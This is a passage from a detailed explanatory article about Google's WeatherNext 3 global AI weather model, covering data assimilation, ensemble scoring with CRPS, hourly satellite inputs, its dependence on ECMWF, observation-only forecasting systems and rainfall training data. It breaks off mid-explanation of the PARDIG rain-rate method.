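# WeatherNext 3: Google's global weather model that starts from live satellite data

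## How global forecasts are made, and what Google released

WeatherNext 3 is a computer model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Google DeepMind and Google Research announced it on 3 September 2026. It is an AI weather model, a neural network that learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change, whereas a conventional model calculates those changes from the equations of physics. It still relies heavily on conventional forecasting. Part of its starting data and most of its training data come from a physics-based system, and Google judges its accuracy largely by comparing it with such systems.

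### From observations to an analysis

A forecast starts from the state of the atmosphere at one moment, everywhere and at every height. No set of instruments provides this. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys measure the air around them and leave wide gaps. Satellites cover the globe, but they record radiation, from which forecasters have to infer temperature and humidity. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose data and forecasts are the standard of comparison for most of this field, receives about 800 million observations a day. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues report in *From space to forecast* that around 60 million of these are available to its forecasting system after quality control.

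Even so, there are far fewer observations than variables to fill in. A typical operational model has about a billion variables and some ten million observations, according to the Met Office's *Data assimilation methods*. Forecasters fill the gap with an earlier forecast. In an example from the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all*, they estimate the state of the atmosphere at 12 UTC (the universal clock time that all weather services share) by taking the six-hour forecast that started at 06 UTC and correcting it with the observations made at 12 UTC, allowing for the likely errors in both. This procedure is called data assimilation, and its result, a gridded best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, is called an analysis.

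ECMWF's version of the procedure, in use since 1997, covers a period of time rather than a single instant. The system repeatedly adjusts the initial conditions of a short forecast, within the laws of physics, until the forecast closely matches the observations from that period, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation. The resulting analysis is therefore based partly on measurements and partly on the model. Observations dominate in well-observed regions, but the model's errors can remain in the analysis elsewhere, or for quantities the model handles badly.

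### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A physics-based model starts from the analysis. It divides the atmosphere into grid cells stacked in layers and uses the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics to compute how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell will change over a short interval. It repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches the end of the forecast. ECMWF's global model has cells about 9 km across and 137 levels. Clouds and radiation involve processes much smaller than a cell, so the model uses approximate formulas, called parameterisations, for their average effect.

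All this takes a supercomputer. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a paper that set out a common test for AI and physics-based models, put one 15-day run at about 52 minutes on 64 machines with 128 processor cores each. It also cited estimates that useful forecasts of mid-latitude weather reach about 10 days ahead, while the atmosphere itself limits them to about 15. Roughly half of the extra five days would have to come from better models and the other half from better starting conditions.

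A forecast is already several hours old when users can get it, because gathering observations and running the model take time. Its nominal start time is the time of the atmospheric state it starts from. Lead time is measured from the nominal start to the time being forecast, while operational lead time is measured from when users can get the forecast, so it is shorter. For example, if a forecast with a nominal start of 00 UTC reaches users at 07 UTC, its prediction for 12 UTC has a lead time of 12 hours but an operational lead time of five hours.

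The distinction matters when reading accuracy claims. In *WeatherNext 3*, the paper describing Google's new model, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) count lead times from the nominal start in all but one of their tests. They assume a forecast takes about seven hours to become available, and they point out that nobody uses a six-hour forecast in practice, since the weather it describes has already happened.

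Grid resolution is the spacing between neighbouring points at which a model gives values. Researchers usually state it in degrees of latitude and longitude. A spacing of 0.25° is about 28 km at the equator, which Google rounds to 25 km. It also gives 0.1° as 10 km and 0.05° as 5 km. The east–west distance shrinks towards the poles and is half as large at 60° latitude. Finer grids quickly require more computation because they have more points. A global grid has about 1.04 million points at 0.25° and about 6.5 million at 0.1°. Finer grids also show more local detail, since a valley or a strip of coast narrower than one cell cannot have its own temperature.

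### Ensembles, and how to score them

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the starting state can grow into a large one some days later, and every analysis contains small errors. A single forecast doesn't show how far the weather could plausibly depart from it, which users need to know. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with the same start time that differ from one another to show the uncertainty. Each forecast is called a member. In a physics-based ensemble, forecasters create the differences by making small changes to the initial conditions and to the model's physics. If 35 of 50 members predict rain in a town on Thursday, the ensemble gives a 70% chance of rain, and over many such cases it should rain about 70% of the time. ECMWF produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet* on the subject.

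ENS, the current version of that ensemble, is the main physics-based benchmark for WeatherNext 3. It has 50 members with altered starting conditions and physics, plus an unaltered control. According to ECMWF's user guide, *Medium Range Ensemble*, ENS has a grid spacing of about 9 km and runs four times a day, with two runs forecasting 15 days ahead and two forecasting six.

WeatherNext 3 takes as input the starting fields of HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. HRES had become identical to the ENS control, and ECMWF (2026) removed the duplication in an upgrade on 12 May 2026. ECMWF now calls the term "HRES" obsolete in its user guide, but Google's researchers still use it.

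ECMWF also has an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, which became operational on 1 July 2025 and is the main point of comparison in Google's live test. Like ENS, it consists of 51 forecasts. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, give its resolution as about 30 km, which is much coarser than that of ENS.

Scoring an ensemble is less obvious than scoring a single forecast. A good score has to reward members that land near what happened, and it must not punish the ensemble for admitting honest doubt. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble of $N$ members $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and an observed value $y$, it is

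$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_i-x_j| .$$

The score is the mean distance from the members to the observation, minus half the mean distance between members. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the forecast, such as degrees.

If three members predict 18, 20 and 22 °C and the thermometer then reads 21 °C, their errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, which average 1.667 °C. The other term is half the mean distance between members, taken over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Those distances add up to 16 °C, so their mean is 1.778 °C and half of it is 0.889 °C. The score is 1.667 − 0.889 = 0.778 °C.

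If all three members had forecast 20 °C, the second term would have been zero and the score would have been 1 °C, the absolute error of a single forecast. The spread therefore improved the score here, but too much spread can make it worse. Members of 15, 20 and 25 °C have the same average but score 1.444 °C, because their larger errors add more to the score than their wider spread subtracts. In the long run, an ensemble gets its best score when its members vary as widely as the real outcomes do.

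A second way to write the score shows why. Plot the share of members at or below each temperature, which climbs in steps from 0 to 1. Plot beside it the same curve for the observation, which jumps from 0 to 1 at 21 °C. CRPS is the squared gap between the two curves, added up along the temperature axis:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz .$$

For the members at 18, 20 and 22 °C, the gap is 1/3 over the first two degrees, 2/3 over the next degree and 1/3 over the last. The sum of the squared gaps, each multiplied by its width in degrees, is again 0.778.

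The formula understates the spread of small ensembles because its second term averages in the distance from each member to itself, which is always zero. A "fair" version leaves out these zeros by dividing by $N(N-1)$ instead of $N^2$. The three members then have a mean distance of 16/6, or 2.667, and the score falls to 0.333 °C. The ordinary formula counts half as much spread as the fair one when there are two members, but nearly the same amount when there are 64.

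Google trains the model with the fair version because training compares two members at a time. For the published scores of the 64-member ensemble, Rasp and colleagues used the ordinary version, partly because it reflects the finite ensemble that users receive. The exception was the high-resolution ENS data, of which they had downloaded only 48 members. They scored it with the fair version, which if anything slightly favours ENS.

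### Learning from ERA5

Weather services improve their models and assimilation systems every year or so, which makes their old analyses inconsistent over time. A reanalysis avoids this by running one fixed system over the observations of past decades. ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, uses the version of ECMWF's model that was operational in 2016 and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a 0.25° grid. Most AI weather models have trained on ERA5.

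GraphCast, which Google DeepMind posted as a preprint in December 2022 and published in *Science* in 2023, is an example of such training. The network takes in two states of the atmosphere six hours apart. Each state consists of 227 numbers at every grid point: five quantities near the surface, such as temperature and wind, and six more at each of 37 levels above. The network then predicts how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours. During training, a program compares the predicted state with the ERA5 state for the same hour, measures the squared error, and adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce it. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast on 39 years of data in about four weeks, using 32 of Google's AI chips.

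GraphCast is given no equations of motion. Anything it captures about fronts and storms comes from patterns in the weather record. It forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next input. Forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one chip. In tests on past weather, GraphCast had smaller errors than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

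Training on squared error tends to blur forecasts. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the two, which shows a weaker storm spread over both paths. GraphCast's maps therefore became blurrier as lead time grew. Lam and colleagues tested whether this explained its advantage over HRES by blurring HRES in the most favourable way as well, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of the targets. The blur was still a practical defect, because a smeared storm is no use to someone who needs to know how strong the wind might get.

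GenCast, Google's first ensemble model in this line, dealt with the problem by generating separate possible futures. It appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. For each 12-hour step, the network starts with random noise and refines it in several passes into a plausible state of the atmosphere. Different noise produces a different ensemble member. Each member stays sharp, although their average is blurry. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) reported that the model had a better CRPS than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, with 50 members in each ensemble.

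WeatherNext 2 followed on 17 November 2025. It kept the 0.25° grid, shortened the basic step to six hours, and produced each step in a single pass through the network, which made it about eight times faster than GenCast. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. They trained the network directly on CRPS, first using ERA5 and then fine-tuning on the starting fields of HRES, because an operational model needs data that are available in real time and ERA5 is not.

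In the early comparisons where Google's models beat ECMWF's, Lam and colleagues and Price and colleagues scored Google's models against ERA5, and HRES and ENS against ECMWF's operational starting fields. This is reasonably fair, since each model starts out in agreement with its own kind of analysis, but it measures how well a model predicts the next analysis rather than what a thermometer or rain gauge will read. Rasp and colleagues warned in *WeatherBench 2* that ERA5 sometimes differs greatly from rain gauges, and both GraphCast's and GenCast's developers left rain out of their main results because they didn't trust the ERA5 rain figures.

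### The release of September 2026

By 2026, AI models were fast and accurate by the usual measures, but they had two weaknesses that WeatherNext 3 was meant to fix. One was coarse output. Most AI models worked at 0.25° and in six-hour steps, while ENS offered 0.1° and hourly values. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps in April 2025, both of ECMWF's ensembles predicted too little. AIFS ENS seemed to underpredict the rain by more than ENS did, and Lang and Magnusson name its coarser grid as one likely reason.

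The other weakness was relying on analyses alone, both for training and as a starting point. Such a model inherits the analyses' biases and cannot use a satellite image that arrives after the latest analysis. Its forecasts can also get worse when the system that produces the analyses changes. In ECMWF's tests of its May 2026 upgrade, feeding the new analyses to the older version of its AI model increased errors in temperature near the ground by up to 20%. Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe in *Implementation of AIFS v2* how they had to retrain the model on samples of the new data to fix this.

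WeatherNext 3 still uses the analysis but adds observations to it. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the model takes in live images from geostationary satellites, which allows a new forecast every hour, and it trains on weather-station readings and two satellite-based estimates of rainfall. It gives temperature and humidity near the ground on a 5 km grid, other surface quantities at 10 km and the atmosphere above at 25 km. Google describes this as roughly five times sharper than WeatherNext 2, but that ratio applies only to surface temperature and humidity, and the upper-air grid is no finer than before. New outputs include cloud cover and solar radiation, which Google offers to solar farm operators along with wind speed at 100 m, about the height of a turbine. Google began using the forecasts in Search, Maps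 and its Gemini assistant on the day of the announcement, and it opened the data to outside users through its cloud services. It still refers people to their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings.

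## Starting a forecast every hour from satellite images

WeatherNext 3 starts a new forecast every hour, although ECMWF produces a new analysis only every six hours. Between analyses, the model receives only satellite images as new observations. These are about an hour old when the model takes them in, while the newest analysis is six to 12 hours old.

### Why the newest analysis is hours old

ECMWF produces global analyses for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. The 06 UTC analysis also uses observations from up to three hours later, because the weather at 08 or 09 UTC is good evidence of what the atmosphere was doing at 06. ECMWF therefore can't finish it before 09 UTC. Rasp and colleagues allow another three hours for production and publication, so the analysis comes out at about 12 UTC, when it is six hours old. It is 12 hours old by the time the 12 UTC analysis replaces it at 18 UTC.

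Data assimilation also takes a lot of computing, because the system has to run a forecast model many times to fit the observations. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount at ECMWF at about 5,000 node-hours a day, roughly 40% of the centre's operational computing. A node-hour is one machine of the supercomputer working for an hour.

ECMWF (2026) described a redesigned assimilation scheme that could later give its member states more frequent analyses on demand, which it said can be vital in severe weather. ECMWF is also working on a more detailed analysis, but the extra computing makes it harder to finish on time.

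A geostationary satellite orbits above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so it always views the same side of the planet and can take one image after another. According to Rasp and colleagues, ECMWF's analysis uses these images only indirectly, which loses information. The study they cite concerns one indirect route, through wind. Software follows a patch of cloud from one image to the next, calculates how fast it moved and estimates its height. The assimilation system then takes in the resulting wind estimate, which doesn't include the cloud's shape, thickness or growth.

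The problem extends beyond geostationary satellites. In *AI-DOP*, ECMWF researchers Boucher, Alexe and colleagues write that it is still difficult to extract all the information in observations through data assimilation. They attribute this to the volume of satellite data, simplified formulas for converting between radiation and quantities such as temperature, and the difficulty of representing uncertainty. In a later talk, *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (2026), Boucher, Alexe and colleagues say that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations.

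### The satellite mosaic

Google gives the images directly to the network. Every hour, Google combines data from several geostationary satellites into one global image, called the satellite mosaic. The data currently come from the American GOES-18 and GOES-19, the European Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11, and the Japanese Himawari-8 and Himawari-9. Their instruments differ in resolution, so Google converts all the data to a common 0.1° grid. Each mosaic is ready about an hour after the time it shows. The training archive goes back to 2016.

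The mosaic has 11 wavelength bands, from 0.64 to 13.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The three shortest, at 0.64, 0.863 and 1.61 micrometres, record reflected sunlight, so they are of no use at night. They show cloud clearly against dark sea, and the 1.61 band helps to distinguish ice cloud from water cloud.

The other eight bands are infrared and work day and night. At 11.2 and 12.4 micrometres the air is nearly transparent, so the satellite measures heat from the ground or, where there is cloud, from the cloud's top. Since air generally gets colder with height, a very cold top usually means a tall cloud, and a top that cools quickly from one image to the next can mean a growing thunderstorm. At 6.2 and 7.33 micrometres, water vapour absorbs the radiation from below, so the satellite measures heat from moist air in the middle and upper part of the weather layer. These two bands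 therefore show moisture even where there is no cloud. Carbon dioxide also absorbs radiation from below at 13.3 micrometres, so that band is useful for estimating temperature and cloud height.

None of the bands measures pressure or wind, and thick cloud hides the air beneath it in every band. The images also show little of the poles, which geostationary satellites view at a very shallow angle or not at all. WeatherNext 3 therefore still needs an analysis to start from.

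### How the inputs fit together in time

Rasp and colleagues give an example for 14 UTC, when the latest mosaic shows 13 UTC and the latest analysis is for 06 UTC. The network takes six hourly images and an atmospheric state for the hour of the first image. The latest six images run from 08 to 13 UTC, so the state has to be for 08 UTC, but ECMWF produces no analysis for that hour. Google therefore uses the 08 UTC values from HRES, the physics-based forecast that ECMWF started from its 06 UTC analysis.

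It also receives the state from six hours earlier, as GraphCast did, because two states show how the weather is changing. Each state includes six images, so the input contains 12.

The table shows the same rule applied to a full cycle. Its last column gives the head start over a version of the model that starts only from the six-hourly analyses.

| Inputs gathered (UTC) | Newest atmospheric state | Newest six images | Forecast available | Head start |
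|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Analysis for 06 | 06–11 | 13 | 0 hours |
| 13 | 1-hour HRES forecast for 07 | 07–12 | 14 | 1 hour |
| 14 | 2-hour HRES forecast for 08 | 08–13 | 15 | 2 hours |
| 15 | 3-hour HRES forecast for 09 | 09–14 | 16 | 3 hours |
| 16 | 4-hour HRES forecast for 10 | 10–15 | 17 | 4 hours |
| 17 | 5-hour HRES forecast for 11 | 11–16 | 18 | 5 hours |
| 18 | Analysis for 12 | 12–17 | 19 | 0 hours |

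The nominal start is the time of the atmospheric state, so it is always six hours before Google gathers the inputs. (An overview diagram in the paper gives the delay as five hours, but the worked examples use six.) The 14 UTC run has a nominal start of 08 UTC, even though its inputs include satellite images from 13 UTC. Those images show only cloud, moisture and some temperatures. The latest full set of winds, pressures and temperatures in the input is for 08 UTC, and is itself a short forecast.

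The first six-hour step of this run goes from 08 to 14 UTC. Those hours have already passed, and the network can use satellite images from most of them to correct the forecast for that period. For example, if HRES has a line of storms forming too late, the images may already show them. Running the model and delivering the forecast takes up to another hour, so users get it at about 15 UTC, seven hours after the nominal start.

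Google trains the network to predict satellite images as well as the state of the atmosphere, because a 15-day forecast has 60 steps and real images are available only for the beginning. Each step produces images in all 11 bands, and the next step takes them as input alongside the predicted state of the atmosphere. A cloud system visible at 13 UTC can therefore continue to develop in the predicted images for that evening and the next day. If the network used images only in the first step, later steps would receive information from them only through the predicted winds, temperatures and humidity.

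*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) provides some evidence on how long such information lasts. It studies an AI model that forecasts the images of a single American satellite. One version of the model used only images, and another also used winds, temperature and humidity from ERA5. The version with ERA5 was more accurate at every lead time. In one infrared band, it also beat a physics-based model for about six hours, then fell behind as the information from the starting images faded. WeatherNext 3 is a global model with a different design, so the six-hour figure may not apply to it. Still, the improvement from adding ERA5 supports Google's choice to combine images with a full description of the atmosphere.

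### What the hourly starts gain

In the paper's only test that accounts for operational lead time, Rasp and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing forecasts started every hour with forecasts from the same model started only at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. For each hour of the day, they took the newest forecast a user could have had from each schedule, assuming that a forecast becomes available seven hours after its nominal start. They then used CRPS to compare the predicted hourly rain with IMERG, NASA's global rainfall estimate.

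Suppose that at 16 UTC a user wants to know whether it will rain at 18 UTC, an operational lead time of two hours. The newest forecast from the hourly version has a nominal start of 09 UTC, so it has to predict nine hours ahead. The newest one from the six-hourly version started at 06 UTC, so it has to predict 12 hours ahead, three more than the hourly version.

The advantage of hourly starts depends on the time of day. At 13 UTC there is none, because the newest forecast in both versions started at 06 UTC. At 18 UTC the advantage is five hours, because the hourly version has a forecast that started at 11 UTC, while the six-hourly version still has the 06 UTC one and won't have its 12 UTC forecast until 19 UTC. The average over a six-hour cycle is 2.5 hours, which Rasp and colleagues round to three.

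In tests, the hourly version could forecast rain two to three hours further ahead than the six-hourly version with about the same accuracy. The improvement was clearest at short lead times, where a few hours can matter a great deal, as with a storm that develops in an afternoon. A few hours make little difference to a forecast for next week, and Google limits the runs between the six-hourly ones to 48 hours.

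Both versions always rely on the same analysis, which in the 16 UTC example is the one for 06 UTC. The hourly version also has three newer images, from 12, 13 and 14 UTC. It starts from HRES's forecast for 09 UTC, whereas the six-hourly version has to predict the weather between 06 and 09 UTC itself. The HRES forecast contains no new observations, so most of the gain probably comes from the images. If so, newer images improved short-range rain forecasts about as much as one would expect from a newer analysis.

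The test covered only rain, so it doesn't show whether wind or temperature forecasts gain as much. IMERG is also partly based on infrared satellite images, so newer images may improve a model's match with IMERG more than they improve its forecasts of the rain that reaches the ground. Rain gauges or ground radar would have provided a more independent check.

The test also doesn't measure the images' total contribution, since both versions use them and Rasp and colleagues report no run without satellite input. They note that WeatherNext 3 improves on WeatherNext 2 especially in humidity at middle and upper levels, and say this "hints" at a contribution from the images. The two water-vapour bands make that plausible, but WeatherNext 3 is also a larger network with more training data, and either change could have improved the humidity forecasts.

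The cleanest way to find out would be to train a second model that differs only in having no images. A test that needs less compute would be to run the existing model with the images replaced by their average values. The model was trained on some inputs like this, because Google used average values in place of the missing images for years before 2016.

ECMWF runs tests of this kind on its own models by withholding one type of observation at a time from the analysis. Its AI model, AIFS, tended to lose more accuracy than the physics-based model when the analysis lacked conventional measurements or microwave or infrared satellite readings. In the tropics, the percentage increase in error could be twice as large. AIFS was still the better model overall because these losses were smaller than its usual advantage. A comparable test of WeatherNext 3 would show users how much accuracy the forecasts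 might lose if part of the mosaic failed.

The images also affect how to read the paper's other accuracy scores, which count lead time from the nominal start. WeatherNext 3 uses observations made up to five hours after that start, while ECMWF's analysis uses observations made up to three hours after. Gupta and colleagues warn that such differences can shift apparent accuracy by 12 hours or more of lead time. Comparing forecasts by nominal start is reasonable for users, who get either kind about seven hours after that time, but it is less useful for judging which model makes better use of the same information.

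### How much still depends on ECMWF

Ars Technica's *Update to Google's AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026) calls the satellite input the biggest change in WeatherNext 3 and says it shortens the lag between current conditions and a new forecast. The lag is shorter for clouds and moisture, but the model does not fully bypass the constraints of traditional modelling.

Google no longer has to wait for data assimilation before a new satellite image can influence a forecast, but its model otherwise depends on ECMWF much as before. The starting winds, pressures and temperatures come from ECMWF's analysis, and in five of every six hourly runs a physics-based forecast has to bring them up to the nominal start time. If ECMWF stopped producing analyses, the hourly runs would soon have no usable atmospheric state to start from, however recent the images. Much of what the network learns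 to predict is also ECMWF data. Rasp and colleagues describe their approach as "augmenting an analysis-based model with observations".

ECMWF told its users in 2026 that its analysis is currently critical to AI forecasting as a whole, because models are trained on it and start their forecasts from it. It added that AI systems able to work without an analysis are "not yet operationally proven".

### Forecasting from observations alone

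Several groups are trying to build such systems, hoping for faster and better forecasts. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate that better starting conditions could extend useful forecasts by four to five days, while better models could add only one or two. *WeatherBench 2* instead cites an even split of the possible improvement between the two.

Even without the analysis, a system still has to combine scattered measurements of different kinds into some description of the atmosphere, as Rivera (2026), who worked for many years as a meteorologist at AEMET, Spain's weather service, points out in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*. A neural network can learn to produce an ordinary analysis, with temperatures and winds on a grid. It can also learn its own numerical description, which need not correspond to temperature, wind or anything else a meteorologist would recognise,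 as long as it leads to good predictions.

HealDA, from researchers at NVIDIA, the US weather agency NOAA and the research organisation MITRE, produces an ordinary analysis. It uses about 10 million measurements from a 24-hour period, including readings from microwave satellites, balloons, aircraft and buoys, to estimate 74 quantities at each point of a 1° grid (about 110 km between points). This takes less than a second on one AI chip, while ECMWF takes about an hour on roughly 1,800 machines to produce the set of analyses that its ensemble starts from.

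Gupta and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why the quality of the analysis matters so much:

$$\|\delta x_t\| \approx \|\delta x_0\|\, e^{(\lambda+\delta\lambda)t}$$

Here $\delta x_0$ is the error in the starting state and $\delta x_t$ is the error after time $t$. The rate $\lambda$ is how fast errors grow in the atmosphere itself, and $\delta\lambda$ is the extra growth caused by faults in the forecast model. Errors roughly double each day, so a forecast that starts with twice the error stays about a day behind, even if the model is perfect.

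This is close to what happened with HealDA. Gupta and colleagues estimate that current AI-made analyses, including HealDA's, have about twice the error of ERA5. When they started three existing AI forecast models from HealDA instead of ERA5, without retraining them, the forecasts lost somewhat less than a day of lead time. Errors grew at nearly the same rate from either start, so the loss came mainly from the larger error in the starting analysis. An ensemble started from HealDA was also less than a day behind ENS. HealDA still depends partly on conventional forecasting, because it learned to produce analyses by imitating ERA5.

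Other systems produce forecasts directly from observations. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* presents Aardvark Weather, a single AI model that replaces the entire forecasting chain. It forecasts ten days ahead on a 1.5° grid, 15 times coarser than the 0.1° grid of WeatherNext 3's surface forecasts. Gupta and colleagues note that Aardvark equals or beats HRES only at the longest lead times, when its maps are visibly blurred. As with GraphCast, the blurring lowers the average error.

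*Huracan* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, makes the strongest claim for this approach. Huracan produces ensemble forecasts on a 1° grid from observations alone, and its developers report accuracy comparable with that of ENS, despite using fewer observations. They scored each system against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues object that CRPS values are not comparable when the analyses differ in sharpness. A blurry analysis lacks the fine detail that is hardest to predict, so a forecast scores better against it. They estimate that this can add a day of apparent accuracy, usually in favor of AI systems. The gap between HealDA and ENS is also about a day, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Huracan has caught up with ENS.

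ECMWF's AI-DOP project (DOP stands for "direct observation prediction") tries to go further by using no analysis or reanalysis at all, even in training. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes the project's model of the same name, which learns to predict from 12 hours of measurements what instruments will record in the next 12. To do this for thermometers, balloons and satellites together, the network has to learn how their readings relate to one another. It can then predict a quantity such as wind in places where nobody measured it.

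Boucher and colleagues compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model at the same reduced resolution, using observations from June 2022. For temperature 2 m above the ground in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP started with an error of 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the physics-based model, and stayed more accurate until day four. For wind near the ground, it stayed more accurate until day ten. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the physics-based model was better. GraphDOP also had larger errors in winter, which its developers attribute partly to a lack of observations of snow and other winter conditions.

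WeatherNext 3 also learns from weather stations, so the strong results near the ground are relevant to it. They suggest that a model can improve on the analysis where there are many direct measurements. The physics-based system still has an advantage in the upper air, where there are far fewer.

An observation-only system can also be much faster. ECMWF's daily GraphDOP prototype delivers its forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrive, according to Boucher and colleagues. WeatherNext 3 takes up to an hour to run and deliver, on top of the wait for its inputs. The prototype's developers still have to work out how to handle an instrument failing or a new satellite replacing an old one.

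AIFS-DOP, which Pinnington and colleagues presented in June 2026, applies the same idea to the AIFS family of models. Two months earlier, Boucher and colleagues had called its preliminary results promising, especially because errors grew less as the forecast went on. ECMWF has also used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct past weather. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that the model produced a global record for 1981 to 2022 in one working day, giving the state of the atmosphere every six hours on a grid of about 112 km. The record reproduced jet streams, storm tracks and El Niño, and its upper-level winds were nearly as accurate as ERA5's at the same resolution. But its hurricanes were too weak, it smoothed out some details, and it had too much moisture in dry regions such as the poles.

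*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that models that both learn and start from raw observations still perform significantly worse than operational physics-based systems. Most of the global ones also use grids of 1° or coarser. ECMWF expects ERA5 and its successor, ERA6, to remain the main source of training data for AI weather models.

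## Choosing what the model learns to predict

A network trained on analyses learns to reproduce them, including their mistakes. If the analyses show drizzle on many days that were dry, the network gets a better CRPS in training by forecasting drizzle on such days, and more years of the same data won't correct this.

ERA5 is least reliable for rain. ECMWF's assimilation system fits temperature, wind and humidity to observations but takes in few measurements of rain itself, so ERA5's rain is largely what the physics-based model produces from the other quantities. *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's own rainfall estimate, compared hourly rain in several data sets for 2016 to 2023. On average, ERA5 had at least 0.1 mm of rain in an hour over 18% of the globe, compared with 10% for IMERG and 7% for PARDIG. But its heaviest rain was lighter than theirs. The wettest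 0.001% of hourly values started at 23 mm in ERA5, 34 mm in IMERG and 59 mm in PARDIG. Comparisons with ground radar in the US, Europe and Japan confirm that ERA5 has light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely. It also produces afternoon showers too early in the day, by two to three hours over the Alps.

ERA5's grid is too coarse to show how temperature near the ground varies within a cell, so a network trained on its single value per cell cannot learn those differences.

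Google kept the analyses as the main target because no other data cover the full depth of the atmosphere without gaps. It also added data that are closer to measurements. The table lists what the current model trained on.

| Target | Source | Period | Grid | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-air wind, temperature, humidity | ERA5, then HRES | 1959–2015, then 2016–June 2026 | 0.25° | 6 hours (a few hourly) |
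| Surface weather, including cloud, sunlight and rain | ERA5, then HRES | 1959–2015, then 2016–June 2026 | 0.25°, and 0.1° from 2016 | 1 hour |
| Satellite images | Satellite mosaic | 2016–June 2026 | 0.1° | 1 hour |
| Rain | IMERG | 2000–September 2025 | 0.1° | 1 hour |
| Rain | PARDIG | 1999–June 2026 | 0.1° | 1 hour |
| Temperature and dew point at 2 m | Stations, ships, buoys | 2016–June 2026 | Individual points | 1 hour |
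| Tropical cyclones | Storm records | 1979–June 2026 | 0.25° | 6 hours |

Google tested the model on 2024 weather using a version trained on data up to the end of 2023. The current model also had to handle ECMWF's upgrade of 12 May 2026, so Rasp and colleagues included ECMWF's trial data from 20 January onwards to give it more examples of the new system.

Since 2016, five of every six hourly surface training targets have been short HRES forecasts rather than analyses. The station archive goes back to June 2001, but the paper lists station training data only from 2016, probably because the station forecasts depend on 0.1° fields, which begin that year.

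### IMERG and PARDIG

Google could use the most accurate version of IMERG, called Final, as a training target even though NASA completes it about four months after the rain falls. Only the inputs to a forecast have to arrive within hours.

IMERG uses data from the satellites of the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) mission. The mission's core satellite carries a radar, which sends out pulses and measures the echoes from rain and snow. Most of the others carry only passive microwave sensors, which record natural radiation from the Earth and its atmosphere. NASA converts these readings into rain rates and adjusts them to agree with estimates that combine the core satellite's radar and microwave data. It then merges the adjusted rates into half-hourly maps on a 0.1° grid.

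The map has gaps wherever no satellite has just passed. NASA fills them by moving the observed rain forwards and backwards in time, a technique called morphing. NASA takes the direction and speed from successive maps of rain and moisture in one of its reanalyses, so even IMERG depends partly on a physics-based model. Beyond about 90 minutes from the nearest microwave pass, rain estimates from infrared images also start to matter. For the Final version, NASA scales the half-hourly values so they add up to a monthly total based on satellites and rain gauges.

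This monthly correction does little to correct the timing of individual showers, and morphing can smooth away fine detail. NASA expects lower skill over frozen surfaces, rugged terrain and coasts. The Climate Data Guide's *IMERG precipitation algorithm and the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) Mission* says IMERG performs no better than numerical models in cold seasons, and sometimes worse. It also warns that changes in the set of satellites can cause artificial jumps in the record, especially in extremes.

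PARDIG also starts from the core satellite's combined product, but Google used it to train a separate neural network, related to the one in WeatherNext 3 but smaller. The radar measures patches of ground about 5 km wide along a strip about 245 km wide, and it returns to a given place only once every few days. The network therefore learned to estimate these measurements from data that exist almost everywhere. Its inputs are four hours of satellite images, atmospheric states from ERA5 or HRES, and microwave soundings, which carry information about temperature, moisture and raindrops at different heights.

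For each two-hour period, the training data contain about 500,000 radar measurements. The program compares the network's estimates with the radar only at the places and times of those measurements. Once trained, the network can produce an estimate for any point, and Google runs it over the whole globe on a 0.1° grid at 15-minute intervals. WeatherNext 3 trains on the hourly totals of these estimates.

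At each point the network gives probabilities for 14 ranges of rain rate, the lowest of which counts as dry. Turning these into a single figure takes some care. The obvious choice is the median, the rate that the rain is as likely to exceed as not. But heavy rain at an exact point is rarely more likely than not, so a map of medians would have too little rain. Shalev and colleagues instead set a lower bar for each rate, chosen so that the finished maps contain each rate about as often as the radar data do. Let $E_k$ be the probability that the rain reaches rate $b_k$, and $\tau_k$ the bar for that rate. The program finds the highest rate that clears its bar and then interpolates towards the next one:

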